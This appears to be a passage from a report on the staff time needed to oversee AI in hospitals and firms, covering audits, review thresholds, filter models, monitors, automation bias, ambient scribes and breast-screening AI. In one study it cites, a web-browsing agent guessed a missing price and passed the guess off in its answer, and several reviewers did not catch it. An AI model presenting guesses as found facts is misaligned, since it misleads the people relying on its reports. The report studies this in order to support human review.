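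The department representatives got no obvious benefit from updating the content. After the launch, the agency that manages the hospital's IT began to require a request form and its approval for every upload. It could not keep up with the requests, so information went out of date. Around July 2024, the hospital moved its rosters to a new app that could not connect to ChatAI. People had looked up rosters more than anything else, and many users switched to the new app. None of these problems came from a decline in the AI's accuracy.

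At the end of the first year, the innovation team compared the benefits with the cost of licences, monthly hosting and staff to support users. It recommended closing the system, and the hospital did so on 28 February 2025. Meetings to review what had gone wrong continued after the closure, and the minutes that Yeow and colleagues collected run to September 2025. The hours spent in these meetings are not reported. As an invented example, six one-hour meetings of five people would add 30 hours of staff time after the system had closed.

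Someone also has to decide what happens to the system's data, record the lessons and tell the people who relied on it. The *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* includes all three tasks. Staff may then have to take back the task the AI used to do. At Mayo, a change in technical systems stopped images from reaching an algorithm that outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. The department already had an alternative, so staff did not have to take the task back, and the team formally withdrew the old algorithm. This freed computing capacity and removed a possible source of confusion.

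Some systems close because the money for upkeep runs out. According to *Increasing Use of a Postpartum and Newborn Chatbot*, ongoing fees to an outside host made it hard to sustain a chatbot for new parents after the project's funding ended. A hospital can reduce this risk by budgeting for hosting, upkeep and eventual withdrawal before it buys a system.

### An annual estimate for ten models

The table below estimates the fixed work for a hospital with ten models. All the figures except the length of an audit are assumptions, which a hospital should replace with its own figures.

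| Task | Calculation | Hours a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check data feeds and failed runs | 15 minutes × 250 working days | 63 | Assumption |
| Look at each dashboard weekly | 10 minutes × 52 weeks × 10 models | 87 | Assumption |
| Audit each model yearly | 75 hours × 10 | 750 | Stanford's estimate for a repeat audit in one setting, assumed to apply to all ten models |
| Hold a yearly review with users and managers | 10 hours × 10 | 100 | Assumption |
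| Test after a change, reset the threshold and revise the protocol | One change per model × 20 hours | 200 | Assumption |
| Trace and fix faults | One fault per model × 10 hours | 100 | Assumption |
| Prepare training | 8 hours × 10 | 80 | Assumption |
| Retire a model | One a year × 60 hours | 60 | Assumption |
| Total | | 1,440 | |

The total is 80 percent of a full-time post of 1,800 hours, but one person could not do all the work because it needs analysts, clinicians, IT staff and managers. The total excludes reviewing alerts and investigating misses, which the earlier formulas cover, and fees for licences, hosting and computing.

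Audits make up just over half the total, so their length and frequency matter most. If each audit took 115 hours, Stanford's average for the first attempt, the total would rise to 1,840 hours. Auditing each model every other year would reduce the original total to 1,065 hours, but a decline could then go unnoticed for up to two years unless another check caught it.

The fixed cost per patient is:

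Fixed minutes per patient = fixed hours × 60 ÷ patients

The next table compares two invented hospitals that each run the same ten models. It assumes that every user spends half an hour a year in training and that an hour of staff time costs US$60.

| | Large hospital | Small hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions a year | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Staff who use the models | 2,000 | 200 |
| Fixed work | 1,440 hours | 1,440 hours |
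| Time users spend in training | 1,000 hours | 100 hours |
| Fixed work per admission | 1.7 minutes | 17.3 minutes |
| Training per admission | 1.2 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Labour value per admission | US$2.93 | US$18.48 |

Training takes the same time per admission in both hospitals because the number of users rises with the number of patients. The fixed work takes ten times as long per admission in the small hospital. If that hospital ran only three models, its fixed work would fall to about 480 hours, or 5.7 minutes per admission, which is still more than three times the large hospital's figure for all ten models.

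The small hospital would also learn less from its audits. If 4 percent of patients had sepsis, it would see 200 cases a year, compared with 2,000 at the large hospital. If the model's sensitivity were 60 percent, even checking every case would leave the small hospital's estimate of it with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 2 at the large one. The small hospital would need ten years of cases to reach the same precision, and the model would almost certainly have changed by then.

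Small hospitals could share some of the work, such as building dashboards, testing new software versions and preparing training. Each would still have to audit the models on its own patients, because accuracy can differ between hospitals, as it did for Epic's sepsis model.

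## Reducing the review load, and what is lost by reducing it

An organisation that cannot spare the hours in these estimates can raise the alert threshold or silence repeat alerts, at the risk of more missed cases. It can also have staff check fewer outputs, make each check quicker, or let software do part of the checking.

| Method | How it saves time | When it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
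| Selective review | Staff check only the outputs most likely to be wrong, or most harmful if wrong | The system's confidence is lower when it is wrong | Confident errors go out unchecked |
| Cited evidence | The reviewer goes straight to the source passage | The citation is real and the reviewer opens it | An omission has no citation to check |
| A second model as filter | Software clears or discards cases before staff see them | The filter recognises the errors that matter, and someone samples what it discards | Nobody sees a case the filter wrongly discards |
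| An automated performance monitor | Software signals which outputs to doubt | Someone has time to respond to the signal | False alarms add reviews, and the monitor can share the system's blind spots |

### Citations and stated confidence

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, July 2026) measured how much review the first two methods save together. It used six tasks from regulated financial services, such as extracting fields from a fund's terms, screening names against a list and summarising a long filing. Four of the tasks used synthetic documents, so the correct answers were certain. Four models did each task in three set-ups, with three repeats, producing 5,093 scored items.

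In the plain set-up, the model only did the task. In the cited set-up, it also had to quote the source passage for each item, state its confidence, and decline to answer if the document did not support an answer. In the self-checked set-up, the model then made another pass to check its output against the source and correct it.

Ahuja then calculated how much of the output a person would have to check to keep remaining errors to at most 1 percent of items. The reviewer starts with the items with the lowest confidence and stops at a set confidence threshold. Ahuja set the threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half, much as a firm would set it in a pilot before deployment.

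| Set-up | Items correct | Share to review | Tests within the 1% limit | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Cited | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Self-checked | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

If each item takes a minute to review, 10,000 items would take 167 hours in the plain set-up, 81 in the cited one and 73 in the self-checked one. The self-checked set-up saved only eight or nine hours more than the cited one and took 2.3 times as long to run as the plain one. Ahuja describes the self-checked set-up as the only one that exceeded the error limit, but the cited set-up also exceeded it in three of 20 tests.

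Citations and confidence figures showed reviewers where to look but did not make the output more accurate. The study introduced them together, so their effects cannot be separated. They also worked much better on some tasks than others. When the models summarised real filings, their stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect output barely better than chance, and about 7 percent of the passages they cited did not occur in the filing, so a reviewer would have had no good basis for skipping any of those summaries.

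Estimates of review time are lower when the review thresholds are chosen with the correct answers in hand. If Ahuja had chosen them that way, the plain set-up would have appeared to need review of only 37.5 percent of its output, when the real figure was 100 percent, about 2.7 times as much. With the answers, one can see that the models made no mistakes when extracting fields and count no review time for that task. A firm in live use doesn't have the answers, and plain output doesn't show which items are doubtful. The gap was much smaller for the cited set-up, at 40 percent with hindsight and 49 percent without, so the 2.7 ratio can't be applied to every published figure.

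The 100 percent figure also depends on the firm having no track record to rely on. After 300 checked items without an error, the firm could reasonably check only a sample.

### Accuracy is a poor guide to the review load

Two equally accurate systems can need very different amounts of review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a study from the company Scale AI, tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether an intensive care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They calculated the reliability of each system together with its reviewers:

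Reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. To meet a reliability target of 76 percent, staff would have to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. At an assumed ten minutes a case, the difference is 16 hours of review per 1,000 cases. Across the 16 systems, that ability to separate right answers from wrong ones had almost no correlation with accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, none of which made a usable threshold, so staff would have to review all its cases.

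Chatrath and colleagues had no one review the cases and instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90 percent of the time. This assumption caps reliability at 90 percent, however much staff review. With GPT-5.4, the combination would fail the target if reviewers were right less than 80.5 percent of the time. A manager who cuts the number of reviews therefore has to make sure the remaining ones are accurate.

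Selective review also misses any type of error that the system cannot detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the US food assistance programme. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the payment-error target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the number to 27.

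### A second model as filter

An insertable cardiac monitor is a small device under the skin that records abnormal heart rhythms and sends alerts to a clinic. Many of the alerts are false or repeat something the clinic already knows. Medtronic's LINQ II detects possible episodes, and neural networks in the cloud then remove the atrial fibrillation and pause episodes that they classify as false.

Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow*, compared 6,109 patients who had this device with 13,211 who had other monitors, using data from 140 US clinics. They scaled the results to a clinic with 600 patients over 21 months:

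| | Other monitors | AI-filtered monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Non-actionable alerts | 8,889 | 3,693 |
| Projected staff time | 1,674 hours | 695 hours |
| Projected staff cost | US$88,232 | US$36,640 |

The difference of 979 hours is about a third of a full-time post. However, Katapadi and colleagues did not time the staff. They multiplied each alert count by 11.3 minutes, a figure from an earlier time-and-motion study, so the hours fall by the same proportion as the alerts. The remaining alerts may be harder and take longer to review.

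The study did not assign devices at random or adjust for differences between patients, and some of the gap may come from the devices themselves. Boston Scientific's monitors produced nearly twice as many non-actionable alerts as Medtronic's other models. The AI-filtered device saved a projected 412 hours a year compared with those other Medtronic models, and 559 compared with all the other monitors.

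Medtronic paid the article's open-access fee, and two authors are Medtronic employees and shareholders. Two others own shares in Octagos Health, the monitoring company that supplied the data. An independent study that timed clinic staff would be stronger evidence, although these interests don't make the alert counts wrong.

Katapadi and colleagues did not measure how many real episodes the filter removed. In the earlier validation tests they cite, it kept all the true pauses and 99.2 percent of true atrial fibrillation episodes, discarding about one in 125 of the latter. An independent heart specialist reviews up to 15 percent of the transmissions that Octagos handles, but that review probably doesn't cover episodes that Medtronic's filter has already removed. A clinic would need access to a sample of those episodes to know what it was missing.

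Filters for written output have a different weakness: they can miss omissions. Many organisations use a language model as a "judge" to check another model's text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with a single planted error, and measured how often they scored the flawed note lower. Chance would be 50 percent. Across eight designs, the judges managed 79 to 94 percent when the error was added or altered content, but only 50 to 63 percent when a fact was missing. Omissions made up more than half of all errors in three published audits of AI scribes.

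Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive version flagged 36.9 percent of the notes that had an omission and 6.2 percent of those that were complete. If 300 of 1,000 notes had an omission, it would flag about 111 of them, along with 43 complete notes. A clinician who read only the flagged notes would read 154 instead of 1,000, but 189 notes with omissions would go into patients' records unread.

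### Stanford's Ensemble Monitoring Model

A performance monitor leaves the decision with a person and signals how far to trust each output. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Stanford's radiology department built for brain-bleed detectors. Five separate models read the same scan as the commercial product, and the monitor counts how many agree with it, which requires no access to the product's internal workings. The monitor signals low confidence if the product reports a bleed and no more than two of the five models agree, or if it reports no bleed and all five disagree.

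The radiologist reading the scan has to respond to the signals. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a Stanford policy brief by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), describes the options as going ahead, looking more closely or asking for a second opinion. A second opinion also takes up a colleague's time. The evaluation used past scans and assumed that radiologists would always correct an error after a second look. It did not measure whether the signals saved radiologists any time.

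Fang and colleagues consider the signals on negative results not worth the false alarms when 5 percent of patients have a bleed. Their figures imply roughly 140 unnecessary reviews and 40 corrected errors per 10,000 scans that the product marked clear. Many hospitals might think 4.5 reviews for each missed bleed found a good use of a radiologist's time. The right threshold also depends on how common bleeds are, which varies within a hospital. At Stanford, 6.5 percent of emergency scans showed a bleed, compared with 34.8 percent of inpatient scans, so someone has to set and maintain separate thresholds.

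The product was sometimes wrong even when all five other models agreed with it. This full agreement occurred on 1,617 of the 2,919 test scans, and 138 of the shared answers were wrong. The study's totals show that 117 of these errors were missed bleeds. Bleeds were much more common in this test set than in ordinary practice, but a radiologist who read scans less carefully when all the models agreed could still overlook the small bleeds that are hardest for the models to detect.

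### Review that exists only on paper

All four methods assume that people carefully check the outputs they do review. *For the record* (2026), a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider health care, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. But it also cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. At that rate, 20 notes would take an hour and a half. If the clinic's timetable leaves only half an hour, the clinician has 90 seconds per note, and the record still shows 20 signed notes, with no sign that the review was shorter.

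Measuring only how long a review takes can make skipped checks look like efficiency. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief. One checks it against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, is satisfied and finishes in six minutes without checking it. The second analyst appears to have saved 28 minutes, but somebody else will have to deal with the two errors.

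Even people with enough time can accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The system was simulated, so these results may not carry over to daily practice.

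Radiologists do not always defer to AI. In a survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, only two of 65 radiologists said they trusted their brain-bleed detector when it conflicted with their own first impression. They had seen many false alarms from that tool, whereas the mammogram experiment began with a run of correct answers. People may check a tool less closely the more reliable it seems.

Explanations do not reliably solve this problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), an article on medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI's output the harder it is to verify, and that giving them the AI's reasons can increase their trust in a wrong answer.

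AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, are especially hard to verify. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each at a large technology company. The participants used or reviewed an agent that browses the web and keeps a log of its actions with screenshots. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and guessed it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

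Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked reasonable. In the second study, they caught 39 percent of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the steps, and 65 percent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added such a list to the log, with links to the evidence. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77 percent with the new display and 73 percent with the old, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.6. A manager who looked only at review times and user feedback would probably have judged the new display a clear success.

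A hospital or firm can test its reviewers by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly challenged 10 percent of the correct ratings. If 50 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, reviewers with the same rates would catch 22 errors, miss 28 and challenge 95 correct outputs.

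### Will better models remove the cost?

A more accurate model leaves fewer errors to correct, and this is a real saving. Whether it also cuts checking time depends on how much damage an undetected error does. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises with time but at a diminishing rate. The checking time that minimises the total cost is:

Checking time = κ × ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

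Here q is the share of drafts with an error, κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, c is the time lost when an error gets through, and R is the time needed to repair one that the reviewer finds. Checking takes more time than it saves when q is below q†. The table uses Lijo's example values of five minutes for κ and ten minutes for R. Lijo's example sets c at ten hours, and the last column shows a much more damaging error.

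| Drafts with an error | Checking time if an error costs 10 hours | Checking time if an error costs 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 35.4 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 23.9 minutes |
| 0.1% | None | 12.4 minutes |

For low-stakes work, the optimists are largely right, because checking almost disappears once the error rate reaches 1 percent. For high-stakes work, a tenfold improvement in the model cuts checking time by only a third, and a 50 percent rise in the number of drafts would cancel that saving. Lijo notes that these results depend on the assumed search pattern. The formula also assumes that people's ability to find errors doesn't change as errors become rarer.

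*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10 percent of cases contained one, and pooling several people's judgements did not reduce the miss rate. A second reviewer may therefore not help much if both reviewers expect to find nothing.

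Suppose a model's error rate falls from 4 to 1 percent while its output grows from 1,000 to 3,000 documents a month. Errors fall from 40 to 30 a month, but staff who check every document have three times as many to read. If they caught 80 percent of errors before and catch 50 percent now that errors are rare (both rates are invented), corrections fall from 32 to 15 and undetected errors rise from 8 to 15. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a review agency halves its error rate while applications triple, so harmful approvals rise by half. It also argues that a person is still needed when another AI does the checking, because someone accountable has to verify that AI's work.

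An organisation can stop routine checking if it has good evidence that errors are rare enough. In Lijo's ten-hour example, it would need to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error, which would take about 59 hours at ten minutes each. If an error took up 1,000 hours instead of ten, the organisation would need about 36,000 clean drafts and 6,000 hours of checking. It might have to start the count again with a new version of the model.

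## Do the savings survive in hospitals?

Suppliers and hospitals usually report how much faster a task becomes. Whether the organisation gains time depends on a longer sum:

Net time saved = old task time − (new task time + review time + correction time + share of fixed monitoring)

Every term is in minutes per output, such as a note or a scan. Each output's share of fixed monitoring is the year's fixed hours times 60, divided by the number of outputs that year. If the AI's output leads to more tests or appointments for patients, the staff time for those belongs in the brackets too.

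Suppose two organisations buy the same AI scribe. Monitoring it takes each of them 144 hours a year, the average per model in the earlier ten-model estimate. The other figures in this example are invented.

| Minutes per note | 20,000 notes a year | 5,000 notes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Old task time | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| New task time (start the recording, file the note) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Review | 2.5 | 2.5 |
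| Correction | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Share of fixed monitoring | 0.43 | 1.73 |
| Net time saved per note | 1.07 | −0.23 |
| Net hours saved in a year | 356 | −19 |

Clinicians in both organisations spend a minute and a half less on each note. In the smaller one, that saves them 125 hours a year, but other staff spend 144 hours on monitoring. The clinicians would be right to report a saving, but the organisation would lose 19 hours overall. It would need 5,760 notes a year to break even in hours. If an hour of a doctor's time costs much more than an hour of an analyst's, the time saved could still be worth more than the time spent on monitoring.

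### Randomised trials of ambient scribes

After its pilot with 20 clinicians, UW Health tested its scribe in a randomised trial. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), 66 clinicians started using the scribe in three randomly assigned waves, and those still waiting served as the comparison. Time spent on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day (0.34 hours, 95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.43). This figure excludes the most extreme 0.5 percent of observations, which Afshar and Baumann attribute to the conversion of log data to a standard working day. With similar exclusions, work outside normal hours fell by about 11 minutes, but that could be due to chance.

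The times come from the health record's logs, so they should include the time clinicians spent reading and correcting drafts there. They leave out oversight by other staff, such as the coders' manual checks during the pilot, which took perhaps 40 hours a week. Even if all 20 pilot clinicians saw patients five days a week, saving 20 minutes a day each would have saved 34 hours a week in total. Manual checking would therefore have used up the whole saving in hours, though perhaps not in money, since coders earn less than doctors. UW Health's net saving depended on having a language model do most of the checking.

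A second randomised trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), found a smaller effect. It assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or no scribe for two months. Nabla reduced time spent on notes by 9.5 percent compared with the control group. With DAX the difference was 1.7 percent, which could easily be chance. These figures cover all the physicians' notes, although they used the scribes in only about 30 percent of visits. If the whole effect came from those visits, Nabla would have cut their note time by about a third.

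Larger studies without randomisation give results close to UW Health's. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises a study in which Rotenstein and colleagues compared 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. Adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the health record overall. The difference between the two figures is within the margin of error, but adopters may have spent some of the saved time on other work on the computer.

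Faster notes do not necessarily shorten visits. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that, in simulated consultations, AI scribes reduced documentation from 36.3 to 11.2 percent of the visit, including review and editing. The visits were not significantly shorter, so a clinic could not have counted on booking more patients.

The pooled evidence is still weak. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, estimates the effect on documentation time at −0.24 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −1.10 to 0.61. That range includes a large saving and a moderate increase.

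### Drafting tools in Germany and Taiwan

*Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* (Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 27 junior eye doctors in Freiburg, Germany, for a year. The AI tool in the study suggests how to finish a sentence in the conclusion of a discharge letter. A senior doctor reviews every letter and sends it back if it needs changes.

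The 11 doctors who kept using the tool sped up from 39.5 to 46.7 words a minute, and the other 16 from 41.8 to 44.4. Each 100 words therefore took users 23 seconds less than before and the others 8 seconds less, a difference of 15 seconds. Review rounds per letter fell from an average of 1.36 to 1.26 among users and from 1.27 to 1.23 among the others, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

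The study therefore gives no sign that the AI shifted work to senior doctors. But Heilmeyer and colleagues counted review rounds, not minutes. If a senior doctor needed 15 more seconds to check 100 words of AI-assisted text, the saving would disappear even if the number of rounds stayed the same. The doctors also chose whether to use the tool, and 13 of the 16 non-users had tried it and stopped. The gain might be smaller in a hospital that required everyone to use it.

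The Taiwanese handover system has a much wider margin. It saved an estimated 474 to 981 hours a month, with operating costs of US$1,871 to US$2,464. Over three months, that is US$2.20 to US$4.45 per hour saved, well below the US$10 at which Chen and colleagues valued an hour of nursing. The logged time includes review and correction but not audits and upkeep, which would have to take 474 hours a month, about three full-time posts, to cancel even the lowest estimated saving.

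The size of the saving is less certain than that margin suggests. The hospitals reorganised the handover document when they introduced the model, so the new layout may account for some of the gain. The baseline also covers only a single month. Nurses often stopped writing during that month to gather information or look after patients, and the logged writing time may include some of those breaks.

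Chen and colleagues also divide the new time into drafting by the AI and review by the nurse. Drafting takes 13 percent of the total in every hospital, shift and month. This constant share suggests they calculated the split from the total instead of timing each part, so other hospitals should not use it to estimate review time.

### Breast screening: fewer readings, more arbitration

In most organised European screening programmes, two specialists read each mammogram separately. If they disagree, colleagues settle the case in a step called arbitration or consensus. In some places, cases also go to this step whenever either reader suspects cancer. Replacing one reader with AI halves the number of readings by specialists, but it can also send more cases to arbitration and call more women back for tests.

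Radiologists in Norway read about 247,000 screening examinations in 2024. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimate that this took 6.5 working years, at one minute per reading. With AI as one of the two readers, it would take 3.3 years. But these readings make up only 9 percent of the work of radiologists at the country's 16 breast centres, so the saving would be 4.5 percent of their time, or about one day a week per centre.

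A higher recall rate could turn that saving into a loss, because each woman called back takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. If the recall rate rose from 3.2 to 5.5 percent, recall work would grow from 6.2 to 10.8 working years, and the programme would lose 1.3 working years overall. On the same figures, it would break even at about 4.8 percent. Hovda and colleagues present the rise as a scenario, and note that recent trials found little or no increase in recalls.

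*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates what would have happened if Google's AI had replaced the second reader at five NHS services in England. Readings would have fallen by 46.4 percent, while arbitrations would have risen by 60.3 percent, from 7,740 to 12,408. With each arbitration counted as five readings, total reader time would still have fallen by 32.1 percent.

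The NHS saving depends on that five-to-one ratio, and the Norwegian timings give several values for it. Consensus took a mean of 132 seconds per case, which is about five times the median reading time of 25 seconds but about three times the mean reading time of 41 seconds, the like-for-like comparison. Because two or three radiologists take part in each consensus, it takes about eight times as much staff time as a single reading. The NHS saving would be 37 percent with a ratio of three and 25 percent with a ratio of eight. Arbitration would have to take as much staff time as 25 readings to cancel the saving.

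In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), 22 specialists actually arbitrated cases, using past mammograms from two London centres. Arbitrations rose by 142 percent at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and by 22 percent at the other, which also arbitrates cases that both readers would recall. Warren and colleagues report a 40 percent saving in reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. Applying that ratio to their published counts gives a saving of about 34 percent, close to the result for the five services.

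Extra arbitration did not significantly increase the number of cancers found. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged, and most of these women's cancers were found only after that screening round. Time spent reviewing a correct flag brings no benefit if the reviewers reject it.

The team also had to adjust the threshold after installation. When two services ran Google's system in the background, it flagged 11.3 and 12.3 percent of women, while the first human reader flagged 3.8 and 5.3 percent. The team reviewed the figures after about two weeks and made the system less sensitive. If the services had used those early results, many more cases would have gone to arbitration.

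### An extra read in Aberdeen

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested AI as an additional check in the GEMINI study. Two people read each mammogram as usual. If they did not recall a woman but the AI flagged her, specialists looked at the images again. This happened to 1,345 of 10,889 women, or 12.4 percent. The specialists recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers that routine reading had missed.

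Of these reviews, 63 percent took 30 seconds or less. Even if every review took the longest time in its recorded band, one person could have done them all in about 18 hours. Two or three people took part, so the total is 36 to 54 hours. Adding an hour for each recall, as in Norway, gives at most eight to ten hours of specialist time per extra cancer.

In live use, the extra read increased the number of readings by 6 percent. The saving in GEMINI comes from a simulation in which the AI also replaces the second reader when it agrees with the first that a woman does not need recall. This combination would cut readings by 31 percent if one person reviewed each extra case, 25 percent if two did and 19 percent if three did.

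Those percentages apply only to mammograms that the AI read. A coding error in an older IT system kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and another 1,260 examinations fell outside the AI's permitted use. If all these women still needed two readers, the saving would fall from 31 percent to about 20 percent across the whole group. Fixing the IT error would recover most of the difference.

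### Reading workload in the latest trials

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. The AI sent each mammogram to one or two readers according to its risk score and marked suspicious areas. Gommers and colleagues found that interval cancers were no more common with AI. Lund University reports a 44 percent reduction in screen-reading workload. That figure is based on the number of readings, so it does not show whether each one took longer.

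The Norwegian timings allow a rough estimate of the net effect. For 1,000 women, a 44 percent reduction means 880 fewer readings, which at 41 seconds each would save ten hours. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis in which the recall rate was 2.2 percent with AI and 2.0 percent without. If that difference was real, the two extra recalls would take about two hours, leaving a net saving of about eight hours.

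A centre that spent 144 hours a year doing all its own monitoring would have to screen 18,000 women a year to break even, but the average Norwegian centre screens about 15,400. National programmes can avoid much of this problem by monitoring the software centrally.

Other designs could save more. In a Spanish trial of 31,301 women, the AI classified low-risk mammograms as normal without a radiologist. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that this removed two thirds of examinations from radiologists' reading. But according to the abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer, the team also ran standard double reading of the same women in parallel, so radiologists must still have read the low-risk images during the trial. De Vries and colleagues note that in Denmark, reading workload fell 33.5 percent and recalls fell 20.5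 percent with routine use of AI. Fewer recalls would save time in addition to the time saved on reading.

### Where the money came from

Most of these studies included some review time, but hardly any showed an effect on spending.

| Study | Review time | Main work left out | Cash saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afshar and Baumann | Included, if done in the health record | Coding checks, training, weekly reviews | Yes, from using fewer human scribes |
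| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | Included, if done in the health record | Training and monitoring | None reported |
| Heilmeyer and colleagues | Juniors' editing timed, seniors' review rounds counted | Seniors' minutes, upkeep | None reported |
| Chen and colleagues | Included | Audits and upkeep | None shown |
| Hovda and colleagues | Consensus and recalls estimated | Testing and monitoring | None, because the saving is an estimate |
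| *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* | Arbitration estimated | Recall clinics, monitoring | None, because the saving is simulated |
| Warren and colleagues | Arbitrations carried out, with their length assumed | Recall clinics, monitoring | None, because the study used past images |
| de Vries and colleagues | Extra reviews timed in bands | Recall clinics, monitoring | None, because the saving is simulated |
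| Gommers and colleagues | Readings counted, not timed | Monitoring | None reported |

UW Health is the exception because it was already paying for virtual scribes, people who write notes remotely, and the AI could replace them. The number of its clinicians using these scribes fell from 250 to 35. Afshar and Baumann report that the cost of the scribe service fell by US$4.4 million, or about US$20,000 for each clinician who stopped using it. They also list a US$2 million budget reduction funded through those savings. They do not give the cost of the AI licences or of monitoring, so the net cash saving is unclear.

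This money did not come from the 20 minutes a day that clinicians saved in the trial, where only 12 of the 66 participants had used any kind of scribe before. Human scribes can also save time. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a scoping review, describes a study by Hess and colleagues in which a human scribe programme at two academic emergency departments cut documentation time by 36 percent. A doctor who moves from a human scribe to an AI one may therefore gain no time, and could lose some if the AI's drafts need more correction. If each note took one minute longer, a clinician with 50 patients a week would spend 50 more minutes on notes. The hospital would still save money, but part of the saving would come from its clinicians' extra time.

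A hospital can also earn more. I.M. Matters (2025), an American College of Physicians publication, reports that financial productivity in one health system's academic primary care clinics was 12.1 percent higher 50 days after clinicians began using an ambient scribe. At ten days the increase was 1.5 percent and could have been chance. The researchers warned of selection bias. Financial productivity can rise because doctors see more patients or because fuller notes support higher charges, which bring in money without freeing any time.

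In breast screening, a time saving spread across many centres is harder to turn into cash. A Norwegian centre that gains one radiologist day a week cannot cut a whole post, but it could use the day to shorten a waiting list or leave a part-time vacancy unfilled. Given the shortage of breast radiologists, the extra time may be worth more to the programme than a smaller wage bill.

### Cancers found and less burnout

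A programme may reasonably accept a small loss of time if AI finds more cancers. In the Swedish trial, sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, while specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, so AI improved detection without more false alarms. Radiologists also had fewer images to read. In GEMINI, the extra read on its own took more time, but many programmes would probably accept eight to ten hours of specialist work for each additional cancer found.

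The number of cancers found does not measure how many women benefit. Four of the 11 extra cancers in GEMINI were ductal carcinoma in situ, which has not yet spread into surrounding tissue and might never cause harm in some women, though three of the four were high-grade. The 44 women whom specialists recalled without finding cancer also went through extra tests and worry. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies up to 2025, notes that no trial had yet reported data on deaths from breast cancer, and that the randomised evidence for better detection came from one country and one AI system.

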